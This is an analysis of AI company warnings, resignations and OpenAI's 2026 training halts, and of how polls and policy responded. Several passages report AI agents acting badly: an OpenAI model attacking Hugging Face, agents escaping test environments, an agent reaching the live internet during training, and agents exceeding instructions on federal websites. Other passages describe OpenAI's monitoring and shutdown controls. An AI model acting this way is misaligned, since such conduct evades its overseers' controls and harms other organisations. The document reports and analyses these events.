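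Two senior Anthropic employees then supported parts of his account under their own names. Evan Hubinger, who led the company's alignment research, put the chance that AI would kill all humans within a decade at more than 10% and said that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. Samuel Marks, the head of another safety team, wrote that more senior employees tended to be more concerned, though he stressed that he spoke only for himself. By contrast, the current OpenAI employees who signed the "right to warn" letter in 2024 did so anonymously.

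Hubinger's estimate wasn't especially new. In a 2022 survey by AI Impacts, the typical machine learning researcher gave a 10% chance of human extinction or a similarly severe outcome from losing control of AI. But it was unusual for a senior employee to say such a thing openly about technology his company was building, while still working there.

American legislators reacted within days. On 10 September, Reuters' *‘AI could kill all humans’* (2026) reported their calls for new rules. The next day, Solender's *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (2026) quoted a House Democrat who wanted to "act with urgency". The News International's *Anthropic insider’s viral resignation reaches congress* (2026) credited the resignation with uniting three senators from opposite ends of the AI debate behind one bill. People familiar with the negotiations told IAPP that the resignation had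 largely motivated the Senate's draft AI safety bill.

These accounts are better evidence than timing alone because they come partly from people close to the decision. Still, Congress was already moving in this direction before Coxon left. Obernolte had introduced the FRONTIER Act in July. *House Democrats want answers from OpenAI and Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that by 11 August, 51 House Democrats had signed letters asking the two companies how their AI agents had escaped from test environments and hacked other companies. The Democrats also called for hearings. In July, more than a thousand AI company employees had asked for ways to slow development, and company heads called for a slowdown within days of Coxon's post.

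Coxon's resignation probably sped up work on a bill and brought in new supporters, but it can't explain why Congress was interested in the first place. An escaped AI agent gave legislators a concrete incident to ask about and made Coxon's warning easier to believe. The people who left OpenAI in 2024 had no such incident to cite.

The amount of money at stake doesn't explain the difference between 2024 and 2026 well. Kokotajlo risked nearly $2 million. It is unclear how much Coxon gave up, although he left when Anthropic was preparing to go public at a valuation that could approach $2 trillion. Support from Coxon's colleagues, the recent hacks and the company heads' statements all seem at least as important as his sacrifice. Two resignations are too few to separate these causes.

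Coxon did not persuade everyone in power, either. According to Hallas's *What you need to know about the AI guardrails debate* (2026), President Trump largely dismissed the concerns about AI as fearmongering. Even before the resignation, some legislators had wanted to suspend AI progress until federal oversight was in place, according to The Straits Times' *‘They’re playing with our lives’* (2026). The resignation gave them a new argument, but the Senate still had only a draft.

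Julie Menin, the speaker of the New York City Council, asked Coxon to testify at a 5 October hearing alongside representatives of large AI companies. The council was already considering a package of AI bills, according to The Straits Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to appear at New York City hearing* (2026). The invitation shows that his resignation gave him access to legislators, but not that he influenced the bills.

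Two days before that hearing, David Robinson announced in The Atlantic that he had left OpenAI after three and a half years. He had led the writing of the safety reports for 12 product launches (The News International, *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits*, 2026). Robinson argued that OpenAI released products and fixed problems as they arose, which guaranteed periodic failures, and that these failures were growing as its AI became more capable. He wanted safeguards as rigorous as those at nuclear plants (Bloomberg, *OpenAI Employee Quits With Call for Nuclear-Level Safeguards*, 2026). OpenAI replied that it kept improving its safety measures.

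Robinson's complaint about the company's culture is harder to turn into law than a ban on exit agreements. It also came when Congress was already drafting a safety bill, so his influence would be difficult to separate from Coxon's. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) mentions reports that OpenAI had recently dismissed three safety researchers over an alleged leak, though it reports no known connection to Robinson's departure.

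### Whether the public noticed

The main repeated polls measured how Americans felt about AI, not whether they had heard of the people who left OpenAI. Their flat results across 2024 could therefore mean either that few people learned of the resignations or that many did and weren't moved. A pollster could distinguish between these by asking whether respondents recognised Leike's or Kokotajlo's name. Including an invented name would show how many people claim to recognise names they don't know.

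Coxon reached a large audience. The News International reported that his post had more than 100 million views within days. One person can account for several views, so this isn't the number of people who read it, and many X users live outside the United States. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *Anthropic Researcher’s Resignation Propels AI Risk into the Public Eye*, also describe a surge in public attention to AI risk and attribute it partly to the company heads who called for a slowdown. Hendrycks's organisation, the Center for AI Safety, wants the subject to receive attention.

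Attention on that scale did not noticeably change general opinion of AI. In Quinnipiac's September 2026 poll, the share of Americans who expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives had hardly changed since March. That question isn't about extinction, so the poll could have failed to measure a change in the belief Coxon was trying to influence.

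## The 2026 calls for a slowdown and OpenAI's pauses

Between July and September 2026, AI company employees and leaders called for slower development, and OpenAI twice stopped part of its own training. Those halts are the closest an AI lab has come to a pause. Most Americans told pollsters they wanted AI to develop more slowly, but many had wanted that before these events, and answers to the few questions that pollsters repeated changed little. Governments responded mostly with voluntary commitments and proposals.

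An OpenAI model's attack on the AI company Hugging Face in July was a partial cause of the warnings, the halts and the political response. It gave employees a stronger reason to warn, OpenAI a reason to stop, and legislators an incident to investigate. A policy that followed a halt could therefore be a response to the attack rather than to the halt.

### When the public learned of each event

OpenAI announced both of its halts after they had begun. Because a halt can't change the opinion of people who don't know about it, the announcement date matters more than the start date when interpreting polls.

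| Event | When it happened | When the public learned |
|---|---|---|
| Employees' letter | 28 July | 28 July |
| OpenAI's first halt | Began by about 4 August | Partly on 7 August, fully on 18 August |
| Amodei's call to slow down | 12 September | 12 September |
| OpenAI's second halt | 20 September to 1 October | 25–26 September |
| OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra | By 28 September | 28 September |

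### The employees' letter

More than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, which asked the American government to back an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. The signatories wrote that society "may need the option to buy time" (quoted in CBS News, *Workers at leading AI companies call for a slowdown in AI development*), but they did not ask for an immediate slowdown. Their request was much smaller than the pause letter's call for a six-month halt.

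Signers also seem to have given up or risked little. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, signed, as did Meta executives and OpenAI researchers, and Sam Altman said he supported pacing AI's progress. In 2023 no leader of Meta had signed the extinction statement, and in 2024 every current OpenAI employee who signed the "right to warn" letter did so anonymously. Employees risk less by signing a letter that their chief executive agrees with. CBS News pointed out that slower development conflicts with the companies' business goals, but the letter would harm their business only if someone acted on it.

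### OpenAI's first halt

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August, gave two reasons for caution. The first was the attack on Hugging Face, and the second was early evidence that Astra, a model the company was about to release, might have reached the "critical" level of hacking ability defined in OpenAI's safety rules. A model reaches that level if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems when given only a broad goal.

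The halt covered only part of OpenAI's work. According to Liu (2026) in the Chinese business outlet Yicai (*“急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周*), the company stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. This training rewards a model for good results. Some of it had resumed by 18 August, but the largest run OpenAI had planned was still on hold. Altman still expected to release new models soon and said the halt would affect later releases.

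OpenAI had given a partial warning on 7 August, when it said it would suspend any work on Astra that did not meet stricter security controls. Cailian reasons in *OpenAI又宣布“暂缓前沿模型训练”？* (2026) that the two-week halt must have begun by about 4 August, two weeks before the announcement. The Associated Press later dated the halt to July, possibly because OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack that month. Most people could not have learned of the halt until 18 August, when American outlets reported it under headlines such as ABC News' *OpenAI pauses some AI training after autonomous cyberattack* (2026).

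The company also tightened its monitoring. Software now checked the model's internal activity at every step as it generated text and passed suspicious cases to an automated investigation system, with the aim of alerting staff within 30 minutes. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, told reporters that he expected models to improve much faster than before, which made these safeguards more urgent.

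### The September calls

In September, when company heads began asking for a slowdown, Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic had already drawn attention to the subject. Amodei wasn't the first to ask. On 9 September Axios published *OpenAI is begging for someone to slow the AI race* (Curi, Mills and Fried, 2026). Two days later, *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reported that Altman had discussed a voluntary pause with his staff. Altman wanted rival companies to join, and Siddiqui thought they might find it hard to agree.

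Amodei called for a slowdown on 12 September, and Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk backed him. Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for ‘Pacing’ AI Development* (2026) reported that Altman thought shifting focus to safety would have drawbacks but was worth it to maintain confidence that American companies were developing AI responsibly. On 23 September he told the United Nations Security Council that OpenAI would slow down and called for global standards, according to Stanciuc's *Sam Altman tells UN Security Council OpenAI will slow down* (2026).

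### The second halt and the shelved model

On 20 September an OpenAI agent reached the live internet during a training run that was supposed to use only a stored copy of the web. The company stopped that run. It later decided to pause all other training and evaluation of its most capable models, and any use of them with tools, according to the OpenAI report quoted in IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026).

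The public learned of this five or six days later. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reported on Saturday 26 September that OpenAI decided to halt training hours after a disclosure on Friday. If that timing is right, the broad halt lasted less than a week, until OpenAI resumed training on 1 October. On 20 September, OpenAI had stopped only the single training run.

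Friday's disclosure concerned separate incidents over the summer in which OpenAI agents searched federal websites and went beyond their instructions, for example by finding public information from the Securities and Exchange Commission and posting it elsewhere online. Condon's article links the halt to these incidents, whereas the report quoted by IANS links it to the agent that got online. Readers of either account would have learned that OpenAI stopped because something had gone wrong, and few would have seen the halt as a sacrifice made to warn others.

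The next Monday, 28 September, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI was holding back its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said that it "didn't quite meet the bar". *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) reports her explanation that the model had become more persistent in completing tasks, and that OpenAI had to weigh this against unauthorised behaviour. The news came a day before Altman was due to address the company's annual developer conference, normally a good occasion to promote a new model.

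### What each step cost

The employees' letter and the company heads' calls required little sacrifice at first, because both depended on others acting. A company that says it will slow down if its competitors do gives up nothing until they agree. Amodei took some commercial risk, since Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public and a slowdown could make them less attractive. But a general slowdown would also burden his competitors.

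OpenAI's pauses cost more, though nobody outside the company can reliably estimate the amount. The company kept selling ChatGPT throughout, so it lost little revenue immediately. The larger cost would come from delaying later models. Meanwhile, it still had to pay for staff and computers.

Financial figures that investors gave to the press, which Liu repeats, put a rough upper limit on that spending. In the three months to June, OpenAI had revenue of $6.7 billion and an operating loss of $12.3 billion, so its operating costs were about $19 billion, or $209 million a day. If the company had stopped all work for two weeks and wasted everything it spent in that time, the waste would have been about $2.9 billion. The actual figure must be far lower, because only part of the company's training stopped and it could use the idle computers for something else. This calculation doesn't include sales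 lost to competitors.

The new monitoring adds about 20% to the computing power that the monitored work uses. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) gives the same estimate. Because this expense continues, the monitoring is an instalment cost, whereas a halt may be closer to a reducible cost if the company can make up the lost time.

OpenAI was under strong competitive pressure. Its revenue grew by 18% between the first and second quarters, which disappointed some investors, while Anthropic's second-quarter revenue exceeded $11.5 billion. In November OpenAI said its pause in training and evaluation put it at a competitive disadvantage, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), a summary of the company's statement.

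OpenAI gave up a planned October release when it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. It released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, so it seems to have gone only weeks without a new flagship model.

### Doubts about OpenAI's motives

Some observers thought that an insincere company might well have announced the first halt too. Commenters quoted by Liu called it a fashionable form of marketing, and others suspected that companies could use "paused for safety" as an excuse when training runs performed badly. Outsiders would find it hard to tell such a pause from one made for safety. Cailian mocked pause announcements as the latest fashion among American AI companies for showing off what their models could do.

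A shortage of computing power is another possible motive for the first halt. By 11 September, OpenAI had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan because demand for Astra was straining its computers, according to Siddiqui. Pausing a large training run would free up capacity for paying customers, so OpenAI could have given up less by halting, although nothing shows that this was the reason it did so.

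OpenAI's account is still more plausible than the explanation that this was pure marketing. The company had to admit that one of its models had attacked another business, and later that an agent had got past restrictions that OpenAI's safety argument relied on. Few companies would choose to advertise themselves with such stories. But OpenAI could have made the same admissions without stopping any training, and it may have expected some of the incidents to become public anyway. Transluce, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, had separately reported that agents apparently from OpenAI tried to hack a Department of Education website.

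A public promise binds a company more tightly when outsiders can see whether the company keeps it. OpenAI's promise to resume training "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards" resembles a binding commitment, but the company judged for itself whether it had met the condition. The commenters in Liu's article made the same complaint about the first halt, asking what evidence would let users check the safeguards.

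### Which polls could have registered the halts

By September, pollsters had begun asking directly about AI's pace, and several published results within two weeks of each other. Reuters' *Americans grow wary as AI anxiety hits new high* (2026) describes a Reuters/Ipsos poll of 1,277 adults, and CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* appeared the same week. YouGov polled Americans for The Economist. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports a survey of 2,140 adults by AP-NORC, a polling centre run by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC. Quinnipiac University published its poll at the end of the month.

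| Poll | Interviews | Finding | Could reflect the second halt |
|---|---|---|---|
| CBS News | Published 18 September | Americans want to slow AI development, not stop it | No |
| Reuters/Ipsos | 17–20 September | 55% say slowing AI is good, 13% bad | No |
| Economist/YouGov | 18–21 September | 53% of Democrats, 45% of independents and 29% of Republicans call AI's risks very serious | No |
| AP-NORC | 24–28 September | 64% say AI is developing too fast | Partly |
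| Quinnipiac | Published 30 September | 47% want to slow development, 30% to stop developing powerful AI until its safety can be evaluated | Possibly |

The first three polls finished before anyone outside OpenAI knew about the second halt. They could reflect the first halt, which had been public for about a month, but also Coxon's resignation and the company heads' calls for a slowdown.

AP-NORC's interviews began the day after Altman's speech at the United Nations and continued through the weekend when the halt became news. People interviewed on 24 September could not have heard of the halt, so comparing their answers with those given on 27 September would test its effect. The test would be weak, because people who answer a survey on its first day may differ from those who answer later. The report that OpenAI had shelved its next model came on the last day of interviews, too late to affect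 many answers.

### Whether opinion moved

A majority already thought AI was developing too fast before the September warnings, so the warnings can't have created that majority. In a May poll, before the employees' letter and both halts, 71% said "too fast". AP-NORC's 64% is lower, but the polls may have differed in their samples or answer options, so the gap doesn't establish that concern fell.

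In April 2023 polls, between 51% and 69% of Americans supported a six-month pause, depending on the wording. In September 2026, 55% told Reuters/Ipsos that slowing AI development would be a good thing. The questions differ, but support for slowing AI was widespread well before any company tried it.

In Reuters/Ipsos polls, the share of Americans who thought AI was having a negative effect on society rose from 36% in August to 39% in September, the highest since the question was first asked in March. Only 11% thought the effect was positive. The September poll had a margin of error of 3 points. If August's was similar, the margin on the change is about 4 points, so the true change could be anything from a fall of 1 point to a rise of 7. Reuters' headline about a "new high" accurately describes the published figures, but the poll can't establish that opinion worsened that month.

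In the same poll, 69% said they had followed news about AI companies calling for slower development and stronger safety standards. If the whole 3-point rise came from this group, opinion within it worsened by about 4 points. Even a 7-point rise would imply a change of only about 10 points in the group. People may overstate how closely they follow the news, and those who had followed this story may already have worried about AI. Still, these figures resemble the modest effects in the larger survey experiments and suggest that lack of attention can't fully explain why national opinion changed so little.

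Answers to Quinnipiac's question about harm and good in daily life had hardly changed since March either. YouGov's surveys suggest more movement, and the title of its September report for The Economist described concerns as "rising quickly". Any rise by 21 September could have followed the July attack, Coxon's post or the company heads' calls, but not the second halt. On YouGov's question about extinction, concern rose only among liberals, as the earlier comparison of 2023 and 2026 found.

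In Britain, YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* presented its results as a measure of public opinion after a week of warnings. Some of the growth in worry began before the warnings, as the Office for National Statistics had already found that the share of British adults who saw more risks than benefits in AI rose 13 points between August 2024 and June 2026.

### Who wanted a slowdown

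In the AP-NORC poll, 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans thought AI was developing too fast. Adults under 30 were also more concerned than those aged 60 or over (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*). In April 2023, by contrast, Rethink Priorities found no party difference in support for a pause, and support was strongest in the oldest group.

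The two surveys asked different questions, so comparing them can't show exactly how much each group changed, though answers to a question Pew repeated show the same reversal by age between 2023 and 2026. The party gap may partly reflect President Trump's opposition to a slowdown, since Republicans who trust him have a reason to doubt the warnings. But answers to other AI questions already differed by party in April, before he rejected the September calls.

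Republicans still supported some safety measures. About eight in ten Americans told AP-NORC that it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and Labow found similar shares in both parties. About as many said the same about protecting workers. Only about half said so about technological innovation, and slightly fewer about competing with China. The parties differed more on competing with other countries and on limiting environmental harm.

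### Slowing down and stopping

Americans were much more divided over how far a slowdown should go. In Quinnipiac's poll, 47% wanted companies to slow down and 30% wanted them to stop developing powerful AI systems until someone could evaluate their safety. The combined 77% is well above the 55% who told Reuters/Ipsos that slowing AI would be good. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 32% called a slowdown neither good nor bad or gave no view, whereas Quinnipiac asked people to pick the closest of four options.

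CBS News found that Americans wanted to slow AI but not stop it, which fits Quinnipiac's result. Most Americans in the CBS poll also worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people. Yet even after months of news about agents escaping their restrictions, 52% of respondents told Quinnipiac they were more concerned about humans using AI to do harm, while 33% were more concerned about AI agents acting on their own.

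Safety standards were more popular than a complete stop. Quinnipiac found that 86% supported making AI companies meet independent standards even if this slowed development, and 9% opposed it. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 73% thought it more important for the United States to develop AI safely than to keep its lead over other countries, while 23% put the lead first. These questions make safety sound attractive and give little detail about the downsides of a slowdown. Someone who supports slower development in general might object if it delayed a medicine or helped a Chinese competitor.

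### Trust in the companies

The calls for a slowdown came from people whom most Americans did not trust. Quinnipiac found that 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, including 45% who had none, and only 3% had a lot. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 73% thought the companies had not gone far enough to prevent serious harm.

Pollsters asked each of these questions only once, so the results can't show whether OpenAI's halts raised or lowered trust. They do limit how much the halts could have raised it. By the time Quinnipiac published its results, the first halt had been public for six weeks, and only 24% of Americans trusted AI company leaders at least somewhat. If the first halt had raised that share by 10 points, it would have been about 14% beforehand. The attacks that led to the halts might also have lowered public trust, which would hide any trust OpenAI gained by stopping.

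People can distrust a company head such as Altman and still take notice when he says his own product needs limits. People who do would probably prefer an outside regulator to OpenAI's own safeguards, which is consistent with the large majority who support independent standards. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, most people also had limited confidence in the companies' ability to regulate themselves.

### Trump's objection and the White House accord

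Trump did not grant the companies' request. The week OpenAI announced its second halt, he met Chinese President Xi Jinping and agreed to share information about AI's dangers and coordinate on safety. He later told reporters that the United States was not going to be "putting on brakes", because it was leading China and intended to stay ahead, as Condon reported.

AP-NORC found that 31% of adults approved of how he was handling AI and 67% disapproved. Democrats had gained little from this disapproval. The poll found that 23% trusted them more than Republicans on AI, 21% trusted Republicans more, and 39% trusted neither party.

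On 29 September, five weeks before the midterm elections, Trump and AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. The law firm Arnold & Porter (2026) explains in *What's In A Name?* that the administration uses "Super Intelligence" as a name for all AI, not just systems more capable than people.

On 3 December the White House added deadlines. Reuters (2026) reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

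These commitments are more specific than the ones seven companies made at the White House in July 2023. Anyone can check whether a company has hired an auditor by a given date. But the accord doesn't require companies to slow down, and one that breaks a voluntary commitment risks embarrassment but no legal penalty.

AI executives already had a White House meeting scheduled when the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, so that news can't have prompted the meeting. The second halt had been public for only three or four days when the accord was reached, so it is unlikely to have caused the accord, though it could have affected the final talks. The July attack and the earlier September warnings came early enough to have led to the accord.

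Trump's public comments suggest that the warnings did not persuade him. According to Condon, he believed fears about AI were overblown. He could still have wanted an accord to answer public concern before an election, or to show that the country didn't need stricter laws. The companies also had a reason to sign, because they could point to the accord as a response to their calls for a slowdown. A draft or memo that named one of the warnings would be much better evidence that the warnings led to the accord than this sequence of dates.

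### Amodei's plan and the charge of regulatory capture

In November Amodei proposed legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). Companies developing frontier models would have to assess risks, submit to outside testing and allow evaluators to work inside their labs. The government could block risky training. A company might also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause, so his plan would slow development only at particular points.

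David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026). Regulatory capture occurs when companies shape rules to serve their own interests, for example by making it too expensive for smaller rivals to compete. Anthropic could benefit this way because a rich company can pay for testing and audits more easily than a new one.

The waiting period and the power to block training are harder to explain as self-interest, because both would most restrict the companies with the strongest models, including Anthropic. A waiting period could protect a leader from being overtaken if it slowed everyone equally, but it would also give competitors time to catch up. The accusation of self-interest would be more convincing if Amodei's rules exempted Anthropic or applied mainly to small companies.

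Sacks's objection illustrates why a proposal for rules is a weaker signal than an unconditional halt. Amodei would bear the full burden of his plan only if Congress passed it, and his competitors would then bear it too. Supporters can see that as fair and critics can see it as strategic, and no one can tell from the proposal alone who is right.

OpenAI made a related proposal on 30 November in *People must remain in control of the future*. Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's president, argued for continuing to build smarter AI while limiting how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Companies would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each limit. The proposal doesn't set the first limit or specify what evidence would be enough to pass it.

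OpenAI's experience of halting by itself seems to have shaped its argument for coordination. The company said that a lab holding back alone could lose ground, and that shared rules would let each company know what its competitors had to do. The argument is reasonable, but OpenAI drew a different lesson from its halts than advocates of pausing alone would have wanted.

### Britain's proposed compact

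Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, made his proposal on the same day as OpenAI. In *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026), he called on countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI, and warned that AI might be near a tipping point at which it improves itself without human direction. Britain plans to use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses of AI.

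The September warnings may have made Britain's proposal for an international agreement more urgent, but the public record doesn't show that they caused it. The proposal resembles the warnings, and the employees' letter had asked for an international effort. But Britain had held a summit on AI safety in 2023 and had kept its AI institute since then, so it had its own reasons to propose another agreement. A parliamentary committee had also pressed for a British AI bill in September, and Burnham indicated that international principles should come first, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026).

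The compact is still a proposal, and it would need agreement from countries including the United States, whose president has rejected slowing down. He might accept principles on disclosure and oversight more easily than a limit on training. Burnham has also set up a cabinet committee on AI, which he can do without anyone else's agreement.

### Binding rules

By early December 2026, none of the responses from Washington or London had legally required AI companies to slow down. The accord is voluntary, the compact does not yet exist, and Amodei's plan would need an act of Congress. Trump and Xi's agreement to share information also does not limit what companies can train.

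Pressure in Congress for binding rules predates most of the September warnings. By the time OpenAI announced its first halt, House Democrats had written to the companies and Senator Bernie Sanders was threatening action, according to the headline of TechSpot's *OpenAI slows AI development after rogue agents raise alarms*. People familiar with the Senate's draft safety bill credited Coxon's resignation, but there is no comparable testimony for either of OpenAI's halts.

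The most definite changes were inside OpenAI. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reports that frontier training now runs without live internet access and that a central system can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of an order. The company also requires a review before a model moves from research to staff use and then to release. OpenAI acknowledges that its stricter requirements are slowing releases, but the company wrote these rules and can change them without legislative approval.

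## What the record implies for a pause by one AI company

OpenAI's halts of 2026 were short and partial, and they followed security failures. No AI company appears to have voluntarily stopped training its strongest models for months at great expense. Any estimate of how such a pause would affect opinion and policy therefore has to rely on evidence from shorter halts and from warnings that involved less sacrifice.

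### The argument that a pause would persuade people

Supporters of a lone pause, who have made their case mainly in online forums, argue that a company that gives up its place in a race worth hundreds of billions of dollars presumably believes the danger is real. People who dismissed earlier letters and speeches as publicity would need another explanation for the pause. Supporters expect governments to take the danger more seriously as a result, and rival companies to face pressure to stop too.

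Two writers have made parts of this argument. When Anthropic suggested a global pause in June 2026, Maxime Fournes, the head of a campaign group, stressed that the alarm came from the lab with the most powerful model. "What does this tell us? That AI is safe?" he asked in PauseAI's *Anthropic calls for an AI pause over safety concerns*. In *We're Not Ready* (2023), Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, argued that a moratorium could do good even with weak enforcement at home and none abroad, partly because it would send other countries a strong signal about the threat. Neither was predicting the effect of one company's halt, since Fournes was discussing a company's statement and Karnofsky was discussing a government ban.

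The most telling support comes from David Sacks, a critic of the companies, who treated a voluntary slowdown as a test of sincerity, as supporters of a pause do. On 12 September, after the heads of four leading labs endorsed slower development, he dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he wrote, "we'll know this was just another bid for regulatory capture" (quoted in Berkowitz, 2026, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*).

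OpenAI widened its second halt within two weeks of that post, yet in November Sacks still called Dario Amodei's proposed rules regulatory capture. This is only weak evidence that a halt wouldn't persuade Sacks, because Amodei runs a different company, and OpenAI's halt was brief and obviously a response to the agent that had reached the internet.

A long pause could cost more than any earlier warning. In September Anthropic was preparing a share sale that could raise $100 billion and value the company at $2 trillion, according to *Why a swift AI pause is unlikely* (Olson, 2026). If a long pause reduced that valuation by 10%, the owners would lose $200 billion on paper, about 100,000 times the nearly $2 million that Daniel Kokotajlo risked when he left OpenAI.

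The credibility of a warning depends both on how much money the speaker gives up and on how much an insincere speaker would gain by being believed. A company might gain rules worth billions to it, while a researcher who resigns might gain some fame. A pause that costs billions could therefore be no more convincing than a resignation that costs a few million.

### Reasons to expect a smaller effect

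Most Americans already think AI is developing too fast, which is the view a pause would encourage. Ortutay and Sanders report that in AP-NORC's September poll, 64% said AI was developing too fast, 27% said the pace was about right and 8% said it was too slow. A pause could persuade only the last two groups. If 40% of them heard about it and one in ten of those changed their minds, the share saying "too fast" would rise by 1.4 points.

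Public concern has as little room to grow on other poll questions. In September, a Quinnipiac University poll found that 91% thought it important for the United States to establish guardrails for AI. Pessimism was already common before the September warnings. In a May survey described in Tech Newsday's *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds* (2026), 51% felt pessimistic about AI's long-term effects on society and 25% felt optimistic.

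Worry about AI has also rarely become a political priority. Trippenbach and colleagues found that web searches for "AI extinction" stayed extremely low through the pause letter, the extinction statement and the Bletchley Park summit. Searches for "AI regulation" were close to zero until late August 2025, when newspapers reported suicides linked to chatbots. Search data are a rough measure, but they fit the researchers' explanation that people engage most with harms they can imagine happening to themselves or their families. A company that stopped training new models would probably keep its existing chatbot running, so most customers would notice no difference.

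Officials may also suspect a business motive, since Olson notes that Sacks and the investor Bill Gurley have argued that a slowdown arranged by the leading labs could preserve their lead. Or they may fear helping China and other rivals, a worry that Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) found among both labs and policymakers. The Straits Times' *Anthropic calls for global freeze in AI development* (2026) reports that Anthropic warned in June that if only one company stopped, its rivals would race ahead.

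Even an official who trusts the company may reject its conclusion. The technology investor Gavin Baker said that Amodei was surely sincere in proposing regulation, but objected to having "a few humans in control of intelligence". Attari and colleagues' climate experiment showed a similar gap between credibility and policy support. A pause counters the charge of hypocrisy, but it doesn't show which law would help.

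### An estimate of the change in opinion

If a share *h* of adults hear of a pause, and opinion among them shifts by *s* percentage points, the immediate change in national opinion is *h* × *s*. If only a fraction *r* of that shift lasts, the lasting change is *h* × *s* × *r*. This arithmetic works for any yes-or-no question, such as whether a person is concerned that AI will end the human race.

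If 40% of adults heard of the pause and concern rose by 8 points among them, national concern would rise by 3.2 points. If half of that rise then faded, national concern would stay 1.6 points higher than before the pause. All three inputs are assumptions, and the evidence allows a wide range for each.

No pollster seems to have asked people whether they had heard of either OpenAI halt, so estimates of *h* must rely on indirect evidence. In Verasight's *June 2026 AI Survey* (2026), 90% of 1,690 American adults had heard of OpenAI's ChatGPT, but only 51% had heard of Anthropic's Claude. People can hear that an AI company has stopped without knowing its products, but journalists could probably interest readers more easily in a pause by the maker of ChatGPT than in one by Anthropic. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll, 69% said they had followed the September calls for a slowdown. That is a generous upper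 limit for *h*, because several company heads made those calls. A range of 20% to 70% seems reasonable.

The shift *s* is the hardest input to estimate, because no experiment has tested it directly. The Reuters/Ipsos polls are consistent with a shift of about 4 points among people who followed the September calls. Support for a pause rose by 15 points after people saw the Existential Risk Observatory's news items, but there was no control group. Hoes and Gilardi's headlines moved average ratings by 3% to 7% of the scale's width, which can't be converted directly into a share of people. A range of 2 to 15 points covers most of these results and allows for a pause being more persuasive than the headlines.

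The only guide to *r* is the earlier research that the observatory cited, in which about half of such effects persisted, so values from a quarter to three quarters are plausible. The table shows the results of changing one input at a time, then of setting all three low or all three high.

| Assumptions | Share who hear | Shift among them | Change at first | Part that lasts | Lasting change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
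| Central example | 40% | 8 points | 3.2 points | 50% | 1.6 points |
| Fewer people hear | 20% | 8 points | 1.6 points | 50% | 0.8 points |
| More people hear | 70% | 8 points | 5.6 points | 50% | 2.8 points |
| Smaller shift | 40% | 2 points | 0.8 points | 50% | 0.4 points |
| Larger shift | 40% | 15 points | 6.0 points | 50% | 3.0 points |
| Faster fading | 40% | 8 points | 3.2 points | 25% | 0.8 points |
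| Slower fading | 40% | 8 points | 3.2 points | 75% | 2.4 points |
| All inputs low | 20% | 2 points | 0.4 points | 25% | 0.1 points |
| All inputs high | 70% | 15 points | 10.5 points | 75% | 7.9 points |

The highest result is unlikely, partly because the inputs aren't independent. People who follow AI closely would hear of a pause first, and many of them are already worried. Wider coverage would reach people who see only a headline, which changes minds less than a long article does. If 70% of adults heard of a pause, it would therefore probably shift their opinions by less than 15 points on average.

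A pause could also affect opinion in only one part of the public. In YouGov's comparison of 2023 and 2026, concern about extinction grew only among liberals. If liberals make up 30% of adults and only they responded to a pause, the immediate national change in the central example would be about 1 point. A change limited to liberals would also put little new pressure on Republican legislators.

An ordinary poll would probably miss the rise in the central example. In June, The Economist/YouGov (2026) interviewed 1,549 people, with a margin of error of 3.5 points. The margin on a change between two such independent polls is about 5 points. A true rise of 3.2 points would produce a statistically significant result only about one time in four, and a lasting rise of 1.6 points about one time in ten. A change would need to be about 7 points to have an 80% chance of being detected, and only the row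 with every input high shows a larger change than that.

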